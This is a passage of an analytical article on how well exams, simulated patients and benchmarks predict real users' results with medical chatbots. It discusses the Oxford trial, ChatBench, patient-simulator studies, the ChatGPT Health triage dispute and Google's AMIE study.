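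Three LLMs and ten scenarios make 30 LLM-scenario pairs. For each pair, the researchers could compare the LLM's score on the relevant exam questions with the score of the participants who used that LLM for that scenario. According to heise online, the exam score was higher in 26 of the 30 pairs, and some exam scores above 80% corresponded to participants' scores below 20%.

Gaps of 60 percentage points are too large to be explained by chance. If the questions were evenly spread, each scenario had about 24, so an exam score of 80% has a standard error of about 8 points. With about 60 responses in each pair, the users' score has a standard error of about 6 points. The standard error of the gap is therefore roughly 10 points.

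Exam scores were usually higher than participants' scores, partly because of the format. A multiple-choice question lists the right answer, so guessing among four options would score 25%, while participants had to name an illness themselves. Some exam questions may also have tested something other than recognizing an illness, such as choosing a treatment. The higher scores alone don't make exams useless for predicting participants' results.

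### An LLM in the participant's place

The simulated patients were closer to the real task than the exams were. According to dhart31, GPT-4o played the patient. It received a scenario, discussed it with one of the three LLMs, and then gave its own answer.

In the instructions VentureBeat quotes, the LLM is a patient who must assess its own symptoms with help from an AI model. The LLM must "simplify terminology used in the given paragraph to layman language" and keep its messages reasonably short, without using medical knowledge or making up symptoms.

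| Who gave the final answer | Relevant condition | Agreed disposition |
|---|---|---|
| LLM alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patient using an LLM | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real participant using an LLM | At most 34.5% | At most 44.2% |

(The simulated patients' score on dispositions comes only from dhart31.)

The simulated patients chose dispositions about as well as the LLMs alone, so the simulation did not reveal that anything would go wrong in conversation. They scored lower than the LLMs alone at identifying conditions, but the drop was only a little over half as large as the participants'.

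The simulated patients probably didn't reproduce the participants' difficulty in choosing among the chatbots' suggestions. In the conversations with real people, the LLMs mentioned a relevant condition 65% to 73% of the time, and about half of those conversations led to a correct answer. If the LLMs mentioned one equally often to the simulated patients, the simulated patients' score of 60.7% would mean that 83% to 93% of the conversations that included a relevant condition led to a correct answer. On that assumption, the simulated patients were much better than people at recognizing good suggestions.

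Telling GPT-4o not to use its medical knowledge when it plays a patient doesn't remove that knowledge. When a reply lists both indigestion and gallstones, what GPT-4o knows about gallstones can still influence its choice. The instructions also asked it to write short messages in plain language, but didn't ask it to imitate other things people do, such as skimming a reply or leaving out a symptom that seems unimportant.

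The simulated patients' results also varied less than people's, according to dhart31. Sixty participants given the same scenario each have their own idea of what matters, but 60 runs of one set of instructions may produce nearly the same patient each time. In that case, more runs would make the average more precise but no more realistic.

(dhart31 adds that accuracy with simulated patients was either 100% or 0% in "26/30 scenarios". The trial had only ten scenarios, and 26 out of 30 is heise online's figure for the exam comparison, so the review has probably confused the two.)

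### Wrong level or wrong order

A cheap test can fail because its scores are too high, or because it puts chatbots or illnesses in the wrong order. Suppose that

users' score = *a* + *b* × test score + *e*,

where *a* and *b* are the same for every pair of LLM and scenario, and *e* is whatever is left over in each pair. If *e* is always small, the test is useful even when its scores are far too high. For example, if simulated patients always scored 26 points above real people on conditions, a developer could run the simulation and subtract 26. One user trial would be enough to find the correction, although someone would have to check now and then that it still worked for newer models.

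If *e* is large, this kind of correction doesn't help. A developer could still release the worse of two chatbots, or add warnings for the wrong illnesses. Ranking the chatbots and illnesses correctly therefore matters more for prediction than estimating how high their scores will be.

The exam results suggest that *e* was large. In four of the 30 pairs, users scored at least as well as the LLM did on the exam, while in others they scored more than 60 points lower. Subtracting a fixed amount from the exam score can't account for both. Multiplying the exam score by a fixed factor doesn't help much either, unless the exam scores in those four pairs were below about 20%, which is roughly the score expected from guessing.

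Bean and colleagues conclude that neither the exam questions nor the simulated patients could predict when an LLM would fail with people. The trial strongly supports this for how high users' scores were, but it provides less evidence about how the scores ranked, particularly among the three LLMs. Their users' scores for identifying medical conditions were within about 3 points of one another, and the standard error of a difference between two arms is 2.7 points. The trial therefore can't show which LLM was best for users, so there was no reliable order to predict. Even with a clear order, a test that ranked three models at random would get it right one time in six.

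Ten scenarios are a better basis, but still a small sample. With an observed correlation of 0.5 between test scores and users' scores, the 95% interval would run from about −0.2 to 0.86, so the test could be useless or very good. Treating all 30 pairs as independent makes the interval look narrower than it should, because each scenario appears three times.

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), a larger study outside medicine, separates the two kinds of failure more clearly. It first tested GPT-4o and a small version of Llama 3.1 on their own, using 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People recruited through Prolific then answered the same questions with one of the two models.

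GPT-4o's average lead over Llama was 25 points when the models worked alone, but only 5 to 9 points when people used them. The model-alone test therefore ranked the two models correctly but greatly exaggerated the difference. It was worse at predicting which questions people would get wrong. The correlation between model-alone and user scores on individual questions was about 0.45, while Chang and colleagues calculated that it would have been 0.88 to 0.94 if the scores had differed only by chance.

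They also tried GPT-4o as a simulated user. Without special training, it greatly overestimated how well people would do, as the Oxford simulation did. They then trained it on real conversations covering 60% of the questions and tested it on the rest.

| Method | Correlation with GPT-4o users' scores | Correlation with Llama users' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user, untrained | 0.41 | 0.39 |
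| Simulated user, trained on real conversations | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The untrained simulation predicted the result less accurately than giving the question to the model alone. Training improved the simulation a lot, but for Llama it was still only slightly better than the much simpler model-alone test. Researchers could train a simulated patient in the same way on the Oxford team's public dataset of 1,800 conversations, but with ten scenarios, few would be left for testing.

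### Patient simulators in 2026

The most common faults of simulated patients are sharing too much and behaving too much alike, according to *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026). Several recent projects try to correct these faults by giving simulated patients human failings.

In *MedDialBench*, Luo, Jiang and Wu (2026) wrote scripts that made simulated patients vague, mistaken, secretive or dishonest, each to a moderate or extreme degree. Claude Opus 4.5 played the patients in 85 cases, and five newer LLMs questioned and diagnosed them. Vague patients caused no significant loss of diagnostic accuracy. Patients who withheld facts lowered accuracy by an average of 9.9 points at the extreme level, and patients who invented symptoms lowered it by 22.4.

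The ranking of the LLMs depended on the kind of patient. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more accurate than GPT-5.4 with cooperative patients (90.6% vs. 82.4%), but less accurate when patients invented symptoms (60.0% vs. 63.5%). The second gap is only three of the 85 cases, so it could be chance. Still, Gemini's accuracy fell much more than GPT-5.4's, and a developer who tested the models only with cooperative patients would not have known this.

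These tests also end once the LLM gives a diagnosis. The simulated patient never has to decide what to believe, so the tests can't reproduce the Oxford participants' failure to use correct suggestions.

*SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) tested three WhatsApp health chatbots in India, South Africa and Kenya, concentrating on patients who play down their symptoms. The chatbots often recognized an emergency but backed down when the simulated user played it down. One told a user who was 18 weeks pregnant that light bleeding after sex was usually not a problem if it had stopped quickly. The Oxford scenarios probably would not have revealed this weakness, because they gave participants no reason, such as losing a day's pay, to argue against going to hospital.

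In *MEDPI*, Fajardo, Proniakin and colleagues (2026) let the simulation determine more of the patient's behavior. Their simulated patients have memories and a changing emotional state, scored on 27 emotions, which influence what they say and what they hold back.

A simulated patient can be difficult without being realistic, and the projects check realism in different ways. Luo and colleagues had another LLM judge whether the simulated patients followed their scripts, and it found that they did in 94.3% of the dialogues that called for difficult behaviour. This check shows whether a simulated patient withheld the information it was scripted to withhold, but not whether real patients withhold the same information.

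Other projects ask experts to judge their simulated patients. For *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), two senior physicians reviewed 32 conversations and found the simulated GP patients' replies clinically plausible. Some of these patients were disoriented or had poor recall. *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) tested a patient made deliberately vaguer than the original simulator's. Physicians preferred the vaguer patient's replies in 46.3% of 41 dialogues and the original's in 24.4%. Mittal and colleagues went further by having local staff compare simulated users with samples of real conversations and revise the simulated users until they seemed representative.

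Expert review can miss important errors in a simulation, because each reply may be plausible even when the replies as a group are not. If 100 simulated patients with gallstones all say where the pain is, a doctor will find nothing odd in any one conversation. But the simulation would be misleading if half of real patients left that detail out.

Comparing simulated conversations directly with human ones can detect such differences, and some projects have tried this. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had ten LLMs answer the questions that clinicians had asked human actors playing patients with respiratory illnesses. The actors averaged 12.9 words per reply, GPT-4o averaged 11.8, and one model averaged 89.7. All ten LLMs kept more closely to the question than the actors did.

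*PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated depression patients with people in crowd-sourced and acted conversations. The simulated patients were wordier and more like one another, and they improved too quickly. They began to move beyond describing their problems by about their third message, while over 40% of the people were still describing theirs after 16 messages.

These comparisons used actors and volunteers because real consultations are private. They also measured how patients talk rather than how well they do. In 2024, the Oxford team compared simulated patients' final answers with those of people who had used the same chatbot on the same cases. None of the other checks on medical simulators described here did this.

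In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) did compare outcomes, using customer service tasks. They gave 165 tasks to 451 people and to 31 LLMs playing customers. The simulated customers were too cooperative and gave details too early, and the AI agent serving them succeeded more often than it did with people. On a 100-point index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. More capable LLMs were not reliably more lifelike, so better models alone may not solve the problem.

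## How far the result applies to real patients and newer chatbots

The Oxford participants were real people playing patients, and they did not need to have the headache or stomach pain they described. The chatbots they consulted date from 2024. Both facts affect how well the result applies to someone who feels ill today and asks a chatbot for help.

### Playing the part of a patient

Ethan Goh, who leads the AI Research and Science Evaluation Network at Stanford University, said in The Star that people who ask about made-up cases may behave differently from people who ask about their own health. This criticism is fair, but it doesn't show whether real patients would do better or worse with a chatbot.

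Role-play distorts the comparison between the groups only if it affects them differently. To eliminate the lead of the control group, who used their normal sources, having real illnesses would have to raise the share of people naming a relevant condition by at least 12.5 points more among chatbot users than in the control group.

The written scenarios probably made chatbots look better than they would with real patients. Participants who forgot a symptom could look back at the scenario, but people at home have to notice and describe their symptoms unaided. Poor descriptions probably do more harm with a chatbot than with a search engine, because the chatbot's reply depends on what the user types. Someone who searches for "bad headache stiff neck" gets pages that list other symptoms, and can compare these with their own.

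The absence of pain and fear may have had the opposite effect. A participant could send one vague message about gallstones without consequence, whereas someone in severe pain has a strong reason to keep asking. Persistence may help chatbot users more than people using search engines, since each new detail can change the chatbot's reply. But frightened people can also read more search results, and pain makes it harder to write a careful message. In the University of Würzburg's experiment, people who had the symptoms when they wrote still produced poorer reports if they thought a chatbot would read them, so being ill does not seem to solve the problem.

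The net effect on dispositions is just as hard to estimate. Fear would push some patients towards more urgent care. Inconvenience would push others towards less urgent care, because a participant can choose an ambulance with one click, while a real patient who calls one may face a night in hospital and a lost day's pay. Most of these effects apply to both groups, so they make the scores less reliable than the difference between them. False reassurance may be an exception, because a patient who hopes to stay at home may be more willing than a participant with nothing at stake to believe a chatbot that suggests a migraine.

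None of these effects seems likely to favour chatbots by 12.5 points, so the control group would probably still lead in naming conditions, though by a larger or smaller margin. The finding on dispositions could change more easily, because a shift of a few points could put either group ahead.

Invented cases are common in this field. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of how accurately apps, LLMs and ordinary people choose a level of care. Only five used real patients' cases, and patients did not enter their own symptoms in any of the four LLM studies. The Oxford trial was more realistic than those four in one important respect, because ordinary people wrote the messages.

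### Whether newer models would do better

An OpenAI spokesperson responded to the trial in an article republished by The Star, saying that ChatGPT's current models were significantly better at answering health questions than the one in the trial. The spokesperson cited internal data showing that many newer models were far less likely to make common mistakes, including errors in potentially urgent situations, and roughly six times more likely to ask a follow-up question.

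Mahdi's explanation of the result suggests that better models might not be enough. He said in Science News that "the problem was interaction with people." The article describes the chatbots as state of the art for late 2024.

Mahdi is probably right about naming conditions, because the LLMs alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, and newer ones could improve that score by only about 5 percentage points.

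His explanation fits dispositions less well, because the LLMs alone got only 56.3% of them right. The review by Kopka and colleagues suggests that this weakness was widespread. In the studies they collected, LLMs recognized 66.7% of emergencies on average, compared with 67.9% for laypeople. In cases that needed only self-care, LLMs were right 10.8% of the time and laypeople 35.6%. If newer models do judge urgency better, as OpenAI says, that could help even if conversations go no more smoothly than before.

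The two positions also overlap, since asking more questions is a change in how a chatbot interacts with people. But the practical effect of a sixfold increase depends on how often the older model asked questions. An increase from 2% to 12% of conversations would still leave most users without any questions, while the same sixfold increase from 15% would reach 90%.

### Later trials of chatbots that ask questions

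*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such questions help people with real symptoms. The researchers recruited Fitbit app users in the United States and randomly assigned them to one of five chatbots, all built on Google's Gemini. 13,917 people completed at least one conversation.

The five chatbots differed in their instructions. One acted like an ordinary chatbot and left users to decide what to mention. The other four drew out more information. Two of these covered the topics doctors learn to ask about, such as when a symptom began and how severe it is, and two chose their own questions. Each chatbot produced a list of possible diagnoses, and the researchers checked whether the first five included the diagnosis the user reported receiving from a healthcare provider.

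In a sample of 517 cases, the chatbots that followed the doctors' topics were right 77.5% of the time. Those that chose their own questions were right 72.1% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All four did better than the ordinary chatbot, by an average of 27.57%. The ordinary chatbot would then have been right about 59% of the time if that figure is a relative increase, or about 47% if it is in percentage points.

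This is good evidence that a chatbot's questions can draw out information that users would otherwise omit, but weaker evidence of how accurate such chatbots are in general. Only 1,228 of the 13,917 people (about 9%) reported a diagnosis. Some of them had received it before they opened the chatbot, so they already knew which details were relevant.

The Oxford trial's 34.5% was the score for participants' final answers. Breda and colleagues contrast their results with this figure, but describe it as the accuracy of the AI after a layperson had passed on the symptoms. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 65% to 73% of the Oxford conversations, which is the closer equivalent to a list of suggested diagnoses. Even that comparison is rough, because the illnesses and the marking were different. The Fitbit study did not score what users concluded after reading the list, so it can't show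 whether questions would also help people recognize the right suggestion.

Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) ran another randomized study with a newer model and asked participants what they thought of the help they received. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, they offered American adults a chatbot in the Google Health app before a medical appointment. Some participants got a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with minimal instructions, while others got the same model with instructions to gather background, explain what to expect and draw up questions for the doctor.

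After the conversation, 73.8% of those with the structured chatbot felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of those with the plain one. Clinicians who reviewed completed conversations also judged the structured chatbot's preparation comprehensive more often (67.2% versus 50.6%). However, the clinicians' and participants' ratings were not significantly correlated. People's satisfaction with a chatbot is therefore a poor substitute for checking what it told them, including in the earlier Google study, where people preferred a chatbot that asked questions.

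The researchers randomized 5,960 people, but their main analysis covers only 802. They excluded many conversations for being empty, unrelated to health or started in the wrong part of the app. Of the people who began, 50% in the structured groups remained in the analysis, compared with 42% in the plain group. The groups may therefore no longer have been alike, which would weaken the comparison between them.

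A trial in China tested the effect of preparing users rather than changing the chatbot. In *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,113 people from 11 provinces who consulted a chatbot built on GPT-4o mini. Half first received short video lessons on topics such as how to begin and end a conversation. The researchers used the conversations to rate people's awareness of their own health needs. Those who received the lessons averaged 2.95, compared with 2.34 for the others. The benefit was twice as large among people aged 40 and over as among younger people.

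This supports Mahdi's emphasis on interaction, since both groups used the same model. It also supports Clive Flashman, chief digital officer of the charity Patient Safety Learning, who argues in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation* (2026) that the public needs to learn how to use commercial AI tools. But the Chinese trial did not test whether people chose the right level of care, which is different from being more aware of their health needs.

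All three studies compared one way of using a chatbot with another. The Chinese team considered including a group that received ordinary care but ruled it out, partly because doctors were so scarce. None of the studies included people who relied on a search engine or their own judgement, so they can show how to improve a chatbot consultation but not whether it is now better than those alternatives. The Oxford control group's lead could have disappeared with newer models, and these studies could not detect that.

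### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

A disagreement about ChatGPT Health, a newer version of OpenAI's chatbot for health questions, shows how much a test's format can affect its result. OpenAI launched it in January 2026. On 23 February, two weeks after the Oxford paper, *Nature Medicine* published a test of it by Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues. They used 60 clinical scenarios, according to MedBound Times' *ChatGPT Health Missed Over Half of Medical Emergencies in AI Triage Test*. The chatbot under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the patient needed.

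Azeem Majeed, a GP and professor at Imperial College London, warned that such tools could falsely reassure people, according to Pulse, a magazine for GPs. OpenAI replied that the test did not reflect normal use. According to Advisory Board (2026), a spokesperson said that people are supposed to add context through follow-up questions, not rely on a single response to a scenario.

The test ruled out any such conversation. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) report in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* that each message set out the case in an orderly way and asked for the level of care as one letter from A to D. The chatbot was instructed to use only the information in the message and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a clarifying question.

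Ramaswamy and colleagues argued that this made the test lenient because real users leave symptoms out, as participants in the Oxford trial did. But real users can also answer questions, and the format prevented the chatbot from asking any, so it is hard to know whether the test was too easy or too hard.

The reported 51.6% error rate for emergencies may also depend on very few illnesses. Fraile Navarro and colleagues name two main emergencies, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, which is a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Each scenario had one version with test results and one without, and the failed cases they examined each came in 16 variants that changed details such as the patient's race and sex. If those two were the only emergencies, there would have been 64 responses, and 33 errors would give the reported rate.

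To find out how much the format mattered, Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested five newer models: GPT-5.2, two versions of Claude and two of Gemini. They used 17 scenarios written by LLMs under a doctor's direction. In 1,275 trials, the models received exam-style instructions like those in the original test. In another 850, they received informal messages like those a patient might type, and replied in free text.

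The models chose the right level of care in 63.6% of the exam-style trials and 70.1% of the patient-style ones, a gain of about 6.4 points. They recognized diabetic ketoacidosis every time in both formats. Correct answers on asthma rose from 74% to 90%. All of that gain came from the longer of two patient-style messages, on which the models improved from 12 to 20 correct answers out of 25. With the shorter message, they were right every time in both formats.

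The researchers then gave each model the same asthma case 25 times with a forced choice of letter and 25 times without one.

| Model | Correct with a forced letter | Correct in its own words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

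Three of the models would have appeared to fail dangerously on a test that accepted only a letter as an answer, although their written advice, which a patient would have read, was to seek emergency care.

But the title of the paper by Fraile Navarro and colleagues claims more than their results support. When they used the original test's exact messages for the two emergencies, the pattern reversed. GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in all 16 variants of each case, while Claude Opus 4.6 chose it in only 7 of the asthma variants and 9 of the ketoacidosis variants. Removing the exam-style instructions from the original messages improved some models' performance and worsened others'. The results therefore depend on the wording of the case and the choice of model, as well as the form of the answer.

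There are other reasons for caution. The team could not test ChatGPT Health because it was unavailable in Australia, where they work. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the replies in the patient-style trials, including their own. Even with messages meant to resemble normal use, the models recommended the wrong level of care in about three trials out of ten (70.1% accuracy).

The dispute only partly affects the Oxford trial. If the researchers made each LLM pick one of the five levels of care, that format could have caused some of the errors behind the LLMs' 56.3% score. The objection applies less to the participants' results, because people could talk to the chatbots for as long as they liked and then had to choose one course of action, as a patient does. Chatbot users and controls also answered the same question, so its form can't easily explain a difference between them.

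Neither Ramaswamy's team nor Fraile Navarro's team randomized human users. Both measured what a chatbot recommends after reading a prepared message, so their figures can't show what people would do with the recommendation. According to Advisory Board, John Mafi, a primary care doctor at UCLA Health, said that a tool for such serious decisions needs a controlled trial before its release.

### A chatbot for patients with appointments

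Google has tested a more specialized chatbot, AMIE, with people who were actually ill. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) report on the test in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*. AMIE is built on Gemini 2.5 and interviews patients much as a doctor does. *The Lancet* published the study in October 2026, according to Schaekermann's *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (2026).

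The patients had booked urgent appointments at a primary care clinic in Boston. Up to five days beforehand, each had a text conversation with AMIE, which asked about the problem, summarized it and invited corrections. It then offered possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. A hundred patients finished the conversation, and 98 of them attended their appointments. Eight weeks later, three doctors used each patient's medical record to decide on a final diagnosis.

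AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. The final diagnosis was among its first three possibilities in 75% of cases and was its first choice in 56%. The 75% is the fairest figure to compare with the Oxford chatbots' 65% to 73%, because those chatbots suggested about two conditions per conversation. By that measure, AMIE's advantage looks modest, though the two sets of patients and illnesses are too different for a precise comparison.

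AMIE may also have influenced the final diagnoses that the researchers used to score it. The patients' doctors received the conversation and AMIE's list of possible diagnoses before the appointment. In 52 of the 98 cases, no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis, so one of AMIE's suggestions might have counted as correct because the doctor had adopted it. AMIE's accuracy was still high in the 46 cases confirmed by a test, although it tended to be higher in the other 52.

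A doctor watched every conversation live and could stop it if there was a risk of harm, but none had to. With no stops in 100 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Clinic staff had already screened out anyone who needed emergency care, so the study provides little evidence about cases like the student's brain haemorrhage. Brodeur and colleagues report that the supervising doctors clarified or corrected something on three occasions. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that doctors corrected or added to as many as six conversations.

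The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients understood their illness better than they would have after an internet search. It also didn't test the decision central to the Oxford trial, because everyone had already decided to see a doctor. Its strength is that patients had real symptoms and could answer questions about them. This suggests that useful conversations don't require the role-play used in Oxford, at least when the chatbot takes a proper history and a doctor is close at hand.

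Some studies of real patients do include a comparison group without a chatbot. In the trial described in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers randomly assigned patients who were about to see a specialist to use a chatbot called PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or not use it. They measured consultation length, care coordination and how easily patients and doctors communicated. These patients, too, were already on a doctor's waiting list before any of them used the chatbot.
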